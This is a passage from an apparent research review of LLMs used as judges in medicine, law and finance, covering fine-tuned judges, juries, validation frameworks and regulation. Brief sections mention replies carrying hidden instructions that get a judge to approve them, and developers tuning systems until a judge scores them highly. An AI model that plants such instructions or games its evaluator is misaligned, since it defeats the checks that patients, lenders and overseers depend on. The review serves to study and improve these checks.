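| Diagnosis, emergency department | 87% | 91% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on every task, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The largest gain, on diagnostic reasoning, came from only 93 scored answers to two cases. PrecepTron reached the physicians' level on three tasks but was 15 points below it on management decisions. As with *PatientAgentBench*, the comparison slightly favours the judges because it measures them against the physicians' agreed or average score.

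A developer who has physicians' scores could also use them to choose a different untuned model for each task. In hindsight, the best choices would have equalled or beaten PrecepTron on four of the five tasks. PrecepTron uses a separately trained set of small matrices for each rubric, so it is closer to four judges than one. The case for fine-tuning is stronger for a hospital that cannot send patients' data to an outside company. PrecepTron runs on a single large graphics processor and was more accurate than all five untuned open-weight models on every task.

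Accuracy within one point is a loose standard when most scores are high, because a judge can often meet it by giving high scores to everything. Weighted kappa is harder to raise this way. It rose from 0.54 to 0.80 on consultation notes but fell from 0.68 to 0.60 on the emergency cases, even though accuracy improved there.

Buckley and colleagues balanced the training data to stop the judge from learning to give everyone a high score. They sorted the answers into low, middle and high scores and repeated answers in the smaller groups up to five times, to bring those groups closer to the size of the largest. On consultation notes, average kappa over three training runs was 0.72 with balancing and 0.51 without it, although accuracy was nearly the same. On the other four tasks, balancing changed kappa by at most 0.02 and slightly lowered accuracy on three. Balancing seems to prevent one failure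 without improving the judge generally.

### Prompting with the same examples

Prompting requires fewer resources than fine-tuning because it leaves the model unchanged. Buckley and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt with the same training cases. Putting five scored examples in the prompt helped on some tasks but lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that scores best, lowered accuracy on management decisions from 72% to 63%.

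Both tests used only Qwen3-32B, so the advice to fine-tune instead of prompting is best supported for open-weight judges of this size. A leading model might make better use of five examples. In the German hospital audit, prompts with examples or detailed rules also improved results in some formats and worsened them in others.

### Learning one panel's preferences

Buckley and colleagues next used PrecepTron to re-mark the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. Its scores reproduced the main finding of each study. For example, GPT-4 again performed at least as well as physicians using conventional resources, and OpenAI's o1 about as well as internal-medicine physicians on emergency cases.

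This result is useful for testing a new model against an old study without reassembling its physicians. It does not confirm the original findings, because PrecepTron learned from scores that the same studies' physicians gave to other cases. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the judge inherits each panel's preferences and biases.

In one case, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first few words about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested three diagnoses: an overactive thyroid with atrial fibrillation, atrial fibrillation alone, and atrial flutter. The woman had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier procedure to treat atrial fibrillation. PrecepTron gave GPT-5 5 out of 5, a score reserved for lists that include the correct diagnosis. The researchers call this a borderline judgement and suggest it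 may reflect the leniency of the physicians' grading.

The case came from an experiment with thousands of answers. GPT-5 appeared to solve 42% of recent case conferences from about 40 words or fewer when it could list ten diagnoses, but only 14% when it could list three. Buckley and colleagues argue that lenient marking does not fully explain such results, but a judge that reproduces a panel's leniency could inflate them.

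Buckley and colleagues propose using the same method to measure how much a conclusion depends on the panel, but they did not test this. Researchers could train one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then compare their verdicts on the same answers.

### Splitting a contract answer into points

Another method is to give the judge smaller questions. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, researchers from Amazon Web Services and the legal-technology company Robin AI asked four lawyers how they review an answer about a contract (Enguehard, Van Ermengem et al., 2025). The lawyers said they check it statement by statement, so the researchers designed a judge that does the same. It divides the answer into self-contained pieces of information, called "Legal Data Points", and tags each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important points that the answer left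 out.

In one example, the question is "What are the payment terms?" The judge produced these tags:

| Point | Tag |
|---|---|
| Payment terms follow the schedule in the statement of services | Correct |
| The customer must pay an invoice within 45 days of receiving it | Correct |
| The order form may set different terms | Irrelevant |
| Late payment may lead to suspension of services, unless the parties are in dispute over the payment | Missing |

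The scores come from counting the tags:

- Correctness is correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2 / 2 = 1.
- Precision is correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2 / 3.
- Recall is correct / (correct + missing) = 2 / 3.
- Relevance is F1, which combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

The "irrelevant" tag is debatable, since an order form that required payment in 30 days would override the 45 days. If a lawyer tagged that point as correct, precision would rise to 1, recall to 0.75 and relevance to 0.86. The split makes this disagreement visible, but someone still has to settle it. The formulas also count every point equally, so a wrong payment deadline lowers the scores no more than a wrong company name.

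With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and no reference answers, LeMAJ's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.70 with lawyers' scores on 170 answers about public contracts, but only 0.26 on a larger private set of contracts. For a standard evaluation tool that used the same model to judge whole answers, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.08 on the same two sets. LeMAJ's correlations for relevance were 0.35 and 0.37.

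Part of the difference between 0.70 and 0.26 may come from the test answers. The researchers added 20 wrong or partly wrong answers to the public set because the models had produced too few, and obvious contrasts make a high correlation easier to reach. LeMAJ and the standard tool also used different prompts, and the researchers refined LeMAJ's prompt for legal work. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from splitting the answers.

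Splitting answers into separate points also affected how much lawyers agreed with each other. Two lawyers scored 150 answers, once as wholes and once point by point. Their agreement on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while agreement on relevance barely changed (0.53 to 0.54). Splitting seems to make facts easier to check, but it doesn't seem to help lawyers agree on what matters to the client.

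The judge's most common mistake was being too lenient about detail, which accounted for 90 of the 212 tagging errors the researchers reviewed. They also tested LeMAJ as a filter that sends only doubtful answers to lawyers. On the public contracts, it cleared 51 of 150 answers, saving roughly 30% of the review time. Lawyers gave the cleared answers an average correctness score of 0.96, so some errors got through.

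The fine-tuned judge that agrees most with experts overall can still miss rare errors. In an attempt to make LeMAJ cheaper, researchers trained Claude Haiku, a smaller model, on lawyers' tags, and its agreement with the lawyers rose from 0.45 to 0.82. The lawyers had found 24 incorrect points in the test answers, but the fine-tuned judge flagged none. After the researchers added invented errors to the training data, it flagged 23 points as incorrect, and overall agreement slipped to 0.81. They did not report how many of those 23 were among the lawyers' 24.

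### Marking the parts that earn credit

When a question has a reference answer, experts can mark the parts that matter. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) did this in *GREEKBARBENCH* for 310 questions from the Greek bar exams. In one, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must say who is liable. The reference answer is that the assistant is liable for her own negligence (Article 914 of the Civil Code) and the dermatologist is liable as her employer (Article 922).

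Legal experts highlighted the passages of each reference answer on the facts, the cited articles and the legal analysis. Within those passages, they marked the words that an answer must cover to count as correct. The judge checks whether the candidate's answer covers the highlighted material, then scores each of the three parts from 1 to 10. Highlighting takes the experts less time than assigning points to every element.

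To test the method, two Greek lawyers scored LLMs' answers to 87 questions. Chlapanis and colleagues then compared the judges with the lawyers using soft pairwise accuracy, which measures whether they rank the LLMs alike and with similar confidence:

soft pairwise accuracy = average of (1 − |p for the lawyers − p for the judge|) over all pairs of LLMs

Here p is a p-value for the claim that one LLM is better than the other, so a value near 0 means the scores clearly favour that LLM. If p is 0.02 by the lawyers' scores and 0.30 by the judge's, the judge gets 0.72 for that pair. It gets less than full credit because its scores favour the same LLM less clearly than the lawyers' scores do.

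| Judge | Without marked passages | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The judges received the reference answer in both conditions, so the gains came on top of the benefit of having a reference, which the finance studies had already found. With the marked passages, GPT-4.1 mini did as well as the much more expensive model in its family, and it predicted the lawyers' scores about as well as one lawyer's scores predicted the other's (0.85). Gemma 3 27B was the best judge without the marked passages but got worse with them. Some weaker models may not handle the longer instructions well, though the results do not establish the cause.

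These figures measure how well a judge ranks LLMs, not how accurately it marks one candidate's essay. They also cover only a few LLMs, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

### Why five judges are not five opinions

A jury is supposed to cancel out its members' individual errors. How well this works depends on whether the judges make different errors. Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average is then:

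variance of the average = (variance of one judge / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Independent judges would have an r of 0, and their average would have a variance of one judge's variance divided by n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance by the same amount:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For five judges with r = 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5. Ten judges would be worth about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

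If each judge's scores typically vary by one point around its usual level of leniency, the average of the five varies by 0.82 points, compared with 0.45 if the judges were independent.

Averaging more judges does not reduce a bias they all share. If each judge scores half a point too high on average, the average of five judges is also half a point too high, and so is the average of 500. The errors of five judges could have a correlation (r) of 0 even if all five are too lenient, because r measures whether errors rise and fall together and ignores a constant error.

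A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of general answers with known winners. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another about safety, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. On the first dataset, judges from different companies had almost the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models did (0.40). Choosing judges from different companies therefore did little to make their errors independent, though it may avoid favouritism towards one company's answers.

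Leading models and small open-weight ones shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the small models made many more errors, so the mixed jury's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can also create false findings, for example when ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of answers are counted as 1,000 independent observations. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, this mistake made the difference between two sets of answers look statistically significant in 28% of samples where a proper test found no significant difference.

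Asking the same judge several times helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that errors in repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. Using a vote of five verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts. When Qwen3-4B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, their final verdicts were 89.7% accurate, compared with 90.0% for GLM-5.1 alone. The researchers did not record when the software failed to read a verdict and substituted a default, so they do not attribute the changes to the debate itself.

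### When a jury helps

The best medical evidence for juries comes from *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025). For each of 30 hospital patients, senior physicians chose three facts that a discharge summary must include, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment. Ten LLM judges then voted on whether each fact appeared in AI-written summaries, and seven physicians did the same.

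On summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81, higher than most of its members achieved alone. A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six was 0.67 on average. On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 0.02 higher than a single physician's. The set-up combined voting with narrow questions chosen by clinicians, so voting explains only part of the jury's performance.

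Other healthcare results favour juries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li and colleagues found that juries had some of the highest agreement with experts among the 13 studies that reported it, including 90% in one study on lung-cancer care. MedHELM's jury agreed with clinicians about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared a jury's diagnosis scores with those of expert panels and found a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a second human panel.

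None of these three comparisons shows that a jury is better than its best member, and studies that compare the two are less favourable to juries. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, three judges checked replies to simulated users with psychosis for faults such as endorsing a delusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had a kappa of 0.75 with the human consensus, and the majority vote had 0.74. In Feng and colleagues' study of physicians' questions, two of the jury's members matched the physicians' rankings better than the jury did. The three-judge vote in the German hospital audit had no measurable benefit either.

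*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence followed from another. Together, they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the group's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

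The GRAND-ROUNDS results show that averaging the scores of several judges can reduce agreement with experts. On the 19-point diagnostic rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 74% of the marks on average, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. Gemini's scores were close to the physicians' for 68% of answers. The three-model average was close for only 44%, because the two stricter models lowered the average.

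A jury's agreement with experts also depends on its voting rule. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* tested several rules on four judges, all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. When two votes were enough to pass a reply, the jury's kappa with that clinician was 0.30. Requiring all four votes raised it to 0.56, but Grok 4.3 alone had reached 0.55. With the more lenient clinician, the unanimous rule did worse than Grok alone (0.38 against 0.45). Unanimity mainly makes the jury stricter, which helps only if it was too lenient. These figures come from 50 replies, and their intervals overlap widely.

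A majority vote can miss rare errors when only one judge catches them. When Enguehard and colleagues combined three fine-tuned judges into a jury that decided by majority vote, agreement with the lawyers rose slightly to 0.85, but the jury flagged only one incorrect point. They then tried a jury that included two judges trained on invented errors and flagged a point if any one judge tagged it "incorrect". This jury flagged 20 points, with almost the same overall agreement.

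Comparing a jury with its best member is somewhat unfair because a developer needs expert labels to find out which judge is best, although choosing a good jury takes expert labels too. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of replies to people in crisis, tested all 455 possible three-judge juries from a pool of 15 against 2,908 clinician judgements. With so many candidates, one could come first partly by luck, so the researchers also measured the selected jury's agreement on tasks they had not used for the selection, where kappa was 0.726. A second jury with none of the same members ranked the models almost identically. This suggests that the exact choice of jury mattered little for the ranking, although both juries may have shared the same errors.

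Larger juries also need more expert labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each added judge creates more combinations to calibrate and check with the same limited set of labels. A hospital with 100 physician-scored answers may be able to choose reliably among three judges, but not among hundreds of possible juries.

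## Frameworks and rules for evaluators in regulated fields

Researchers have proposed frameworks for checking LLM judges in medicine and finance, but nobody has tested whether following one makes a judge's verdicts safer to use. The legal rules depend mainly on how the judge is used. Usually no specific rules apply to a judge that helps a developer test a product, but one built into a medical device or a credit decision can fall under the same rules as the rest of the system.

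### What published healthcare studies left untested

Chenyu Li and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies published up to January 2026 and recorded which checks each had carried out:

| Check | Studies (of 49) |
|---|---|
| Compared the judge with human experts or involved them in some other way | 36 |
| Tested for any bias | 13 |
| Position bias | 3 |
| Self-preference | 2 |
| Verbosity bias | 1 |
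| Demographic fairness | 1 |
| Whether the judge treats severe errors as worse than minor ones | 0 |
| Stability over time | 0 |

Thirty-six of the studies (73.5%) did not test for any bias, and the only one that assessed demographic fairness covered race but not gender or income. Thirteen studies used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three.

The lack of tests over time is a problem because companies often update a model without changing its name. A hospital that validated a judge in January could be using a different model by June. Clinical guidelines also change, so even a judge that stays the same can go out of date. Repeating the published tests would be difficult because about 40% of the studies did not report their prompts.

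Only one study had reached production, and four were at the prototype stage. Chenyu Li and colleagues believe commercial use is much further along. Companies already sell judges for checking clinical documentation and for evaluating prior authorisation (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment), but rarely disclose how they validated them.

A second review, by Lingyao Li and colleagues, is more favourable. It covers 134 studies up to February 2026, of which 7 date from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. The researchers collected the results of studies that had compared a judge with experts:

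| Measure | Studies reporting it | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% to 96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

They describe this as moderate to strong agreement. However, each median comes from at most a tenth of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to report the result. The medians also combine very different tasks, from checking image quality to scoring counselling replies.

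Some individual results are less reassuring. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but a majority of the experts on only 51%. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A hospital that saw only the 0.78 might expect the judge to notice altered information, which is the kind of error it would most want to catch.

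The two reviews contradict each other less than their tone suggests, because the first counts missing checks across all its studies, while the second summarises performance in the studies that measured it. Both found closer agreement on structured tasks than on open-ended ones, and both recommend that experts keep supervising the judge. Lingyao Li and colleagues also suggest first running a judge in "silent mode", on live cases but with its verdicts hidden from clinicians, to measure its performance before anyone relies on it.

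### MedJUDGE: three tiers and three pillars

Chenyu Li and colleagues turned the gaps they found into a framework called MedJUDGE. A hospital first places the intended use in one of three risk tiers:

- **Tier A (low risk):** research and education, where an error does not directly affect patients.
- **Tier B (moderate risk):** support work such as checking clinical documents, where a person must verify the output before anyone uses it for care.
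- **Tier C (high risk):** uses that can directly influence care, such as triage, diagnosis or medication alerts.

The tier determines how much evidence the hospital needs under three pillars: validity (whether the judge measures what it is meant to measure), safety (what happens when it is wrong) and accountability (who checks it and what records they keep).

| Requirement | Tier A | Tier B | Tier C |
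|---|---|---|---|
| **Validity:** choice of judge | Different model family from the tested system, if possible | Test with a different model family | Test with a panel from several families |
| **Safety:** first bias step | Pass all three tests | Pass all three tests | Pass all three tests |
| **Safety:** second bias step | Where feasible | All critical tests before use | All tests, plus an outside audit |
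| **Safety:** combined error rate | Below 30% | Below 10% | Below 5%, with worst-case analysis |
| **Safety:** deliberate attacks | Not required | Test for hidden instructions | Full attack testing |
| **Accountability:** experts | One site | Specialists from several sites | Several institutions, with the result replicated |
| **Accountability:** monitoring | Fix and record the version | Recalibrate every quarter | Monitor continuously |
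| **Accountability:** documents | Description of the model and its limits | Full validation file | Audit trail and contact with the regulator |

The first bias step checks whether a judge's scores change with the order or length of the texts, or with the scoring scale. MedJUDGE proposes provisional pass marks, such as less than 5% variation when the order changes. A judge that fails any of these tests should not be used at any tier.

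The second step checks for bias that a consistent judge could still have. Chenyu Li and colleagues rate three of its five tests as critical. These three change a patient's demographic details in otherwise equivalent cases, plant errors of known severity, and attribute the same text to different models. The other two check whether the judge still works after guidelines or models change, and whether it works in other medical specialties.

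The judge reads text that someone else controls, so a reply could contain hidden instructions to approve it. The review cites attacks on general-purpose judges with success rates from just over 30% to 98.9%, but it found no tests of such attacks in clinical settings.

Chenyu Li and colleagues also want hospitals to apply the framework to components that aren't labelled as judges, such as safety filters, programs that choose which documents a model sees, and reward models used in training. These components all score or rank clinical content, but none of the 49 studies audited one. A hospital that checked only the components labelled as judges could miss the filter that decides which replies patients receive.

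### How errors combine

MedJUDGE includes formulas for systems with more than one judge. Suppose three judges check a discharge summary in turn, one for factual accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clarity, and each is wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one verdict is wrong is:

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ = 0.39

This exceeds even the Tier A limit of 30%, and every further judge would raise it. MedJUDGE therefore recommends no more than three stages. It also recommends splitting safety-critical judgements among several specialised judges, so a hospital has to weigh the benefit of narrower questions against the added risk of error.

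Chenyu Li and colleagues write that correlated errors increase this combined rate, but in their own formula a correlation of 0.6 lowers it from 39% to 19%. The formula is right about the direction, because judges that tend to be wrong about the same summaries make errors on fewer summaries overall. If all three were always wrong together, the rate would be 15%, the same as for one judge.

Correlation does harm when three judges vote on the same question. With independent errors, the majority is wrong when two or three judges are wrong:

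3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

With a correlation of 0.6, the framework moves this figure 60% of the way back towards the error rate of a single judge:

0.061 + 0.6 × (0.15 − 0.061) = 0.114

The jury's vote triples the cost and lowers the error rate from 15% to 11.4%, which is still above the Tier B limit of 10%.

These figures illustrate the method, but they are weak estimates of how often real judges fail. The 15% comes from intraclass correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, which are not error rates. The 0.6 comes from a finding that LLMs agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is not a correlation between their errors. Still, 0.6 is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models.

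### One use, from start to finish

The Mayo Clinic test of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on surgical patients' questions provides real figures for applying the framework. Suppose a hospital wanted to use this judge to check an AI assistant's replies.

The hospital would first have to choose a tier. If staff read every reply before it reaches the patient and use the judge only to decide which to read most carefully, this is a Tier B use. If replies the judge approves go straight to patients and staff read only the ones it flags, nobody checks most of what patients receive, so this is a Tier C use. The model and prompt could be the same in both cases.

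Under validity, the task suits a single judge because it has defined categories and written guidance. However, the judge and the assistant both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a problem. In Tier B, the hospital would have to repeat the test with a judge from another model family, and in Tier C with several.

For safety, the hospital would run the three tests from the first bias step, then add errors of different severity to otherwise good replies. The added errors would show how serious the judge's misses are, which the published test did not establish. The hospital would also need equivalent questions from patients of different ages, sexes and backgrounds.

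The judge and the physicians disagreed about whether a reply was correct in 85 of 1,285 exchanges, or 6.6%. That is below the Tier B limit of 10% but above the Tier C limit of 5%. For accountability, Tier C would also require experts from several institutions and replication elsewhere, but the published test took place within Mayo Clinic. The judge could therefore become a Tier B tool after more testing, but it would not yet qualify to release replies without a human check.

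The error limits count false alarms and missed faults together, which is a serious weakness. A judge that approved every AI-generated discharge summary in the Dutch study would have an error rate of 3.1% and meet even the strictest limit, despite missing every summary the clinicians rejected. The planted-error test should expose such a judge, but a hospital would do better to set a separate limit on the miss rate.

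MedJUDGE has other gaps. The paper lists omissions, such as a summary that leaves out a drug allergy, as a problem the framework does not yet solve. A hospital may use a benchmark to choose a model that writes to thousands of patients, yet benchmarks seem to belong in Tier A because their results do not affect patients directly. Tier B relies on people checking the output, and they may check less carefully once they have seen that the judge is usually right.

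The framework is conceptual. Chenyu Li and colleagues call each requirement a hypothesis to test and describe the numerical limits as starting points. No hospital has yet shown that judges meeting them cause fewer harmful errors than judges that do not.

### A proposal for finance

In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026), Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues argue that a bank should validate the whole system, not just the model. They draw on their experience of validating AI systems at financial institutions and report no experiment. Under their proposal, a bank would examine five areas: data, model design, performance, governance, and the software and hardware the system runs on. The resulting evidence file would support approval, conditional approval or rejection.

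Under this scheme, evaluators treat an LLM judge's verdict as "diagnostic evidence" about performance rather than as the truth. For example, a bank's lending assistant might score well for tone and fluency but badly for protecting private information. An average would hide this, so the bank would look at each score separately and report the worst cases. If judges disagreed strongly about an answer, the bank would have an expert review it rather than average their scores.

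Payzun and colleagues list 19 ways in which judges go wrong, with a remedy for each. Some are the familiar biases of order and length, and others concern how people use the results. For example, developers may keep changing a system until the judge scores it highly, so the paper recommends changing judges from time to time and adding spot checks by people.

A particularly useful proposal is the replay test, in which the bank reruns a case with one component changed or switched off, for example with a different model or without the retrieved documents. This can show which part of the system caused a mistake. A wrong answer about a loan may come from the model or from an outdated policy document that the system retrieved.

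The proposal is less specific than MedJUDGE. It sets no numerical limits and leaves each bank to decide what is acceptable. This makes it easier to adapt to different products, but two banks could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same judge.

### Judges that monitor compliance continuously

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) objects to treating compliance as something an organisation proves once. A system can pass an audit and then start giving unacceptable answers when its users ask new kinds of questions. GOVLLM, an open-source program Dussert published in May 2026, instead uses LLM judges to score a system's answers while people are using the system.

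The criteria include transparency, human oversight and data privacy, and Dussert links them to the EU AI Act and other European rules. Each criterion has a weight and a minimum score. A model that falls below any minimum is excluded from that use, even if its weighted average is high. New models start in a test zone and need a person's approval to enter production. If their scores later fall too far, the program suspends them.

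Dussert tested four small judges, with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on 49 cases. Each case came with four yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer acknowledged its limitations. The judges' answers matched the expected ones 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, averaged over three question orders. Mistral 7B had the lowest figure, but its explanations supported its own scores 92.7% of the time, which means they often supported a wrong verdict.

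Assigning each criterion to the judge that had done best on it raised the match to 72.6%, from 69.1% for the best single judge. Dussert chose and tested this combination on the same 49 cases, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. The test is also too small for firm comparisons. With about ten cases per criterion, Dussert estimates the uncertainty at close to 30 percentage points either way. Experts have not yet validated the expected answers.

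GOVLLM proposes treating disagreement between judges as a sign that a legal question is unclear and needs a human decision. In production, however, it assigns each criterion to a single judge, so there is no second verdict to compare. Several judges score the same answer only in a separate testing module, and even there the method would miss any violation that all the judges overlook.

Continuous scoring also depends on the judge staying the same. If an update made a judge more lenient, the monitored system's scores would rise without triggering an alarm. GOVLLM reduces this risk by running its judges on the organisation's own machines, where nobody outside can update them. Dussert has not yet tested the monitoring on data from a live system.

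### What each framework would have caught

The table gives a rough comparison of the three frameworks by applying each one's written requirements to several failures described in earlier sections. MedJUDGE was designed only for healthcare, however, and none of the three was designed for legal work.

| Failure | MedJUDGE | Payzun and colleagues | GOVLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned contract judge agreed well with lawyers overall but flagged no incorrect points | Yes, by planting known errors | Yes, by reporting results for each type of error | Only if its test cases included such errors |
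| A judge gave high marks to three Polish rulings that examiners had failed | Yes, by comparison with experts | Yes, by comparison with expert-rated examples | In the test zone, but probably not in production |
| A judge of cryptocurrency transactions copied another component's risk score | Probably not | Yes, by replaying cases with a different score | Probably not |
| A change in the law made a reference answer wrong | Yes, by retesting after rule changes | Yes, if the change triggered a new validation | No, unless someone updated the criteria |
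| A gap in the Thai marking rules divided the examiners but few of the judges | Yes, by measuring agreement among experts first | Possibly, by checking the rubric for ambiguity | No, because most of the judges agreed |

MedJUDGE works best for faults that experts or planted errors can reveal, while the finance proposal works best for faults in how components interact. Unlike a one-time validation, GOVLLM keeps checking after release. A hospital or bank could combine them, using the tests from MedJUDGE and the finance proposal to approve a judge and GOVLLM's continuous monitoring to detect changes in its results.

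### A testing tool or part of the product

The law rarely mentions LLM judges, so an organisation has to work out which existing rules apply. That depends largely on whether the judge is a testing tool or part of the product.

When a developer uses an LLM judge to compare two versions of a medical chatbot, the judge is a testing tool. It never affects a patient directly, and the rules mostly concern the chatbot. But if the developer submits the judge's scores to a regulator as evidence that the chatbot is safe, the regulator has reason to ask how well the judge agrees with clinicians.

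If the same judge blocks unsafe replies in the finished chatbot, it is part of the product. Its errors affect patients, and replacing its model changes how the product behaves. A judge that scores a loan application is likewise part of the lending decision, even if the bank calls it a quality check.

An organisation can move from one category to the other without changing any software. A bank might first use a judge to sample past decisions for review, and later let it decide which new applications an employee reviews. The bank would then need to reconsider which rules apply, because the judge now affects applicants.

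### US banks: guidance that leaves generative AI out

From 2011, the main US guidance on models in banking was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which it issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

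A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". This excludes an LLM judge that writes its verdicts, since it is generative AI. The guidance does cover conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI, so it could apply to a credit-scoring model but not to the LLM judge that a bank uses to check the model's written explanations.

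According to the same footnote, banks should still use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools that the guidance excludes. SR 26-2 is not enforceable and is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

A bank could voluntarily apply several of the guidance's principles to an LLM judge. One is "effective challenge", in which independent experts critically examine a model and have enough authority to force changes. Another is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what later happened. For a fraud judge, this would mean checking its verdicts against confirmed fraud cases as well as investigators' opinions. The guidance also expects banks to validate products they buy, even if the seller keeps some details secret.

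The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing rules that did not fit LLMs but objects that nothing replaced them. The agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance. In mid-May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

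Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about AI governance, outside suppliers and emergency shutdown in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

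The most relevant document for a national bank is a framework for examiners that the OCC (2026) published in autumn 2026. It covers generative and agentic AI, and uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. Its 16 components include testing, performance monitoring, human control and independent challenge. The OCC describes the contents as illustrative and expects to update them regularly.

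The framework classifies a system by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank has given it and the amount of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a small judge that can release a payment needs stronger controls than a leading model that scores old reports.

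The framework partly fills the gap left by SR 26-2, but only for banks the OCC supervises, and the rules may change again. Federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general had asked Congress to move in the opposite direction.

### How banks use judges in practice

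Banks seem willing to use LLM judges in testing but reluctant to let them approve a system. Almost a third of banks have partly automated their testing of generative AI, according to *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net. Few use LLM judges to sign off a model without a person involved. The article is part of a study of 44 banks, so almost a third would be about 14 if all answered. The figure covers all automated testing, so the share using LLM judges may be smaller.

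Other findings from the same study suggest that some banks would struggle to meet the proposed frameworks. A third do not keep logs for generative AI models, and few formally evaluate whether their human checks work. Without logs, a bank that discovered a bad verdict could not easily tell which version of the judge produced it or which other verdicts to review. Untested human checks are also a problem, because both MedJUDGE's Tier B and the banks' own approval process depend on a person noticing what the judge missed.

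### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. Payzun and colleagues point out that a bank's internal assistant and a system that helps assess creditworthiness can face different obligations even if both use the same model. Chenyu Li and colleagues are therefore too broad in describing medical AI and LLMs in general as high-risk under the Act.

The Act as adopted in 2024 lists several high-risk uses that could involve an LLM judge:

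- assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud
- assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance
- triaging patients who need emergency care
- helping a court to research or interpret facts and law
- evaluating students' learning.

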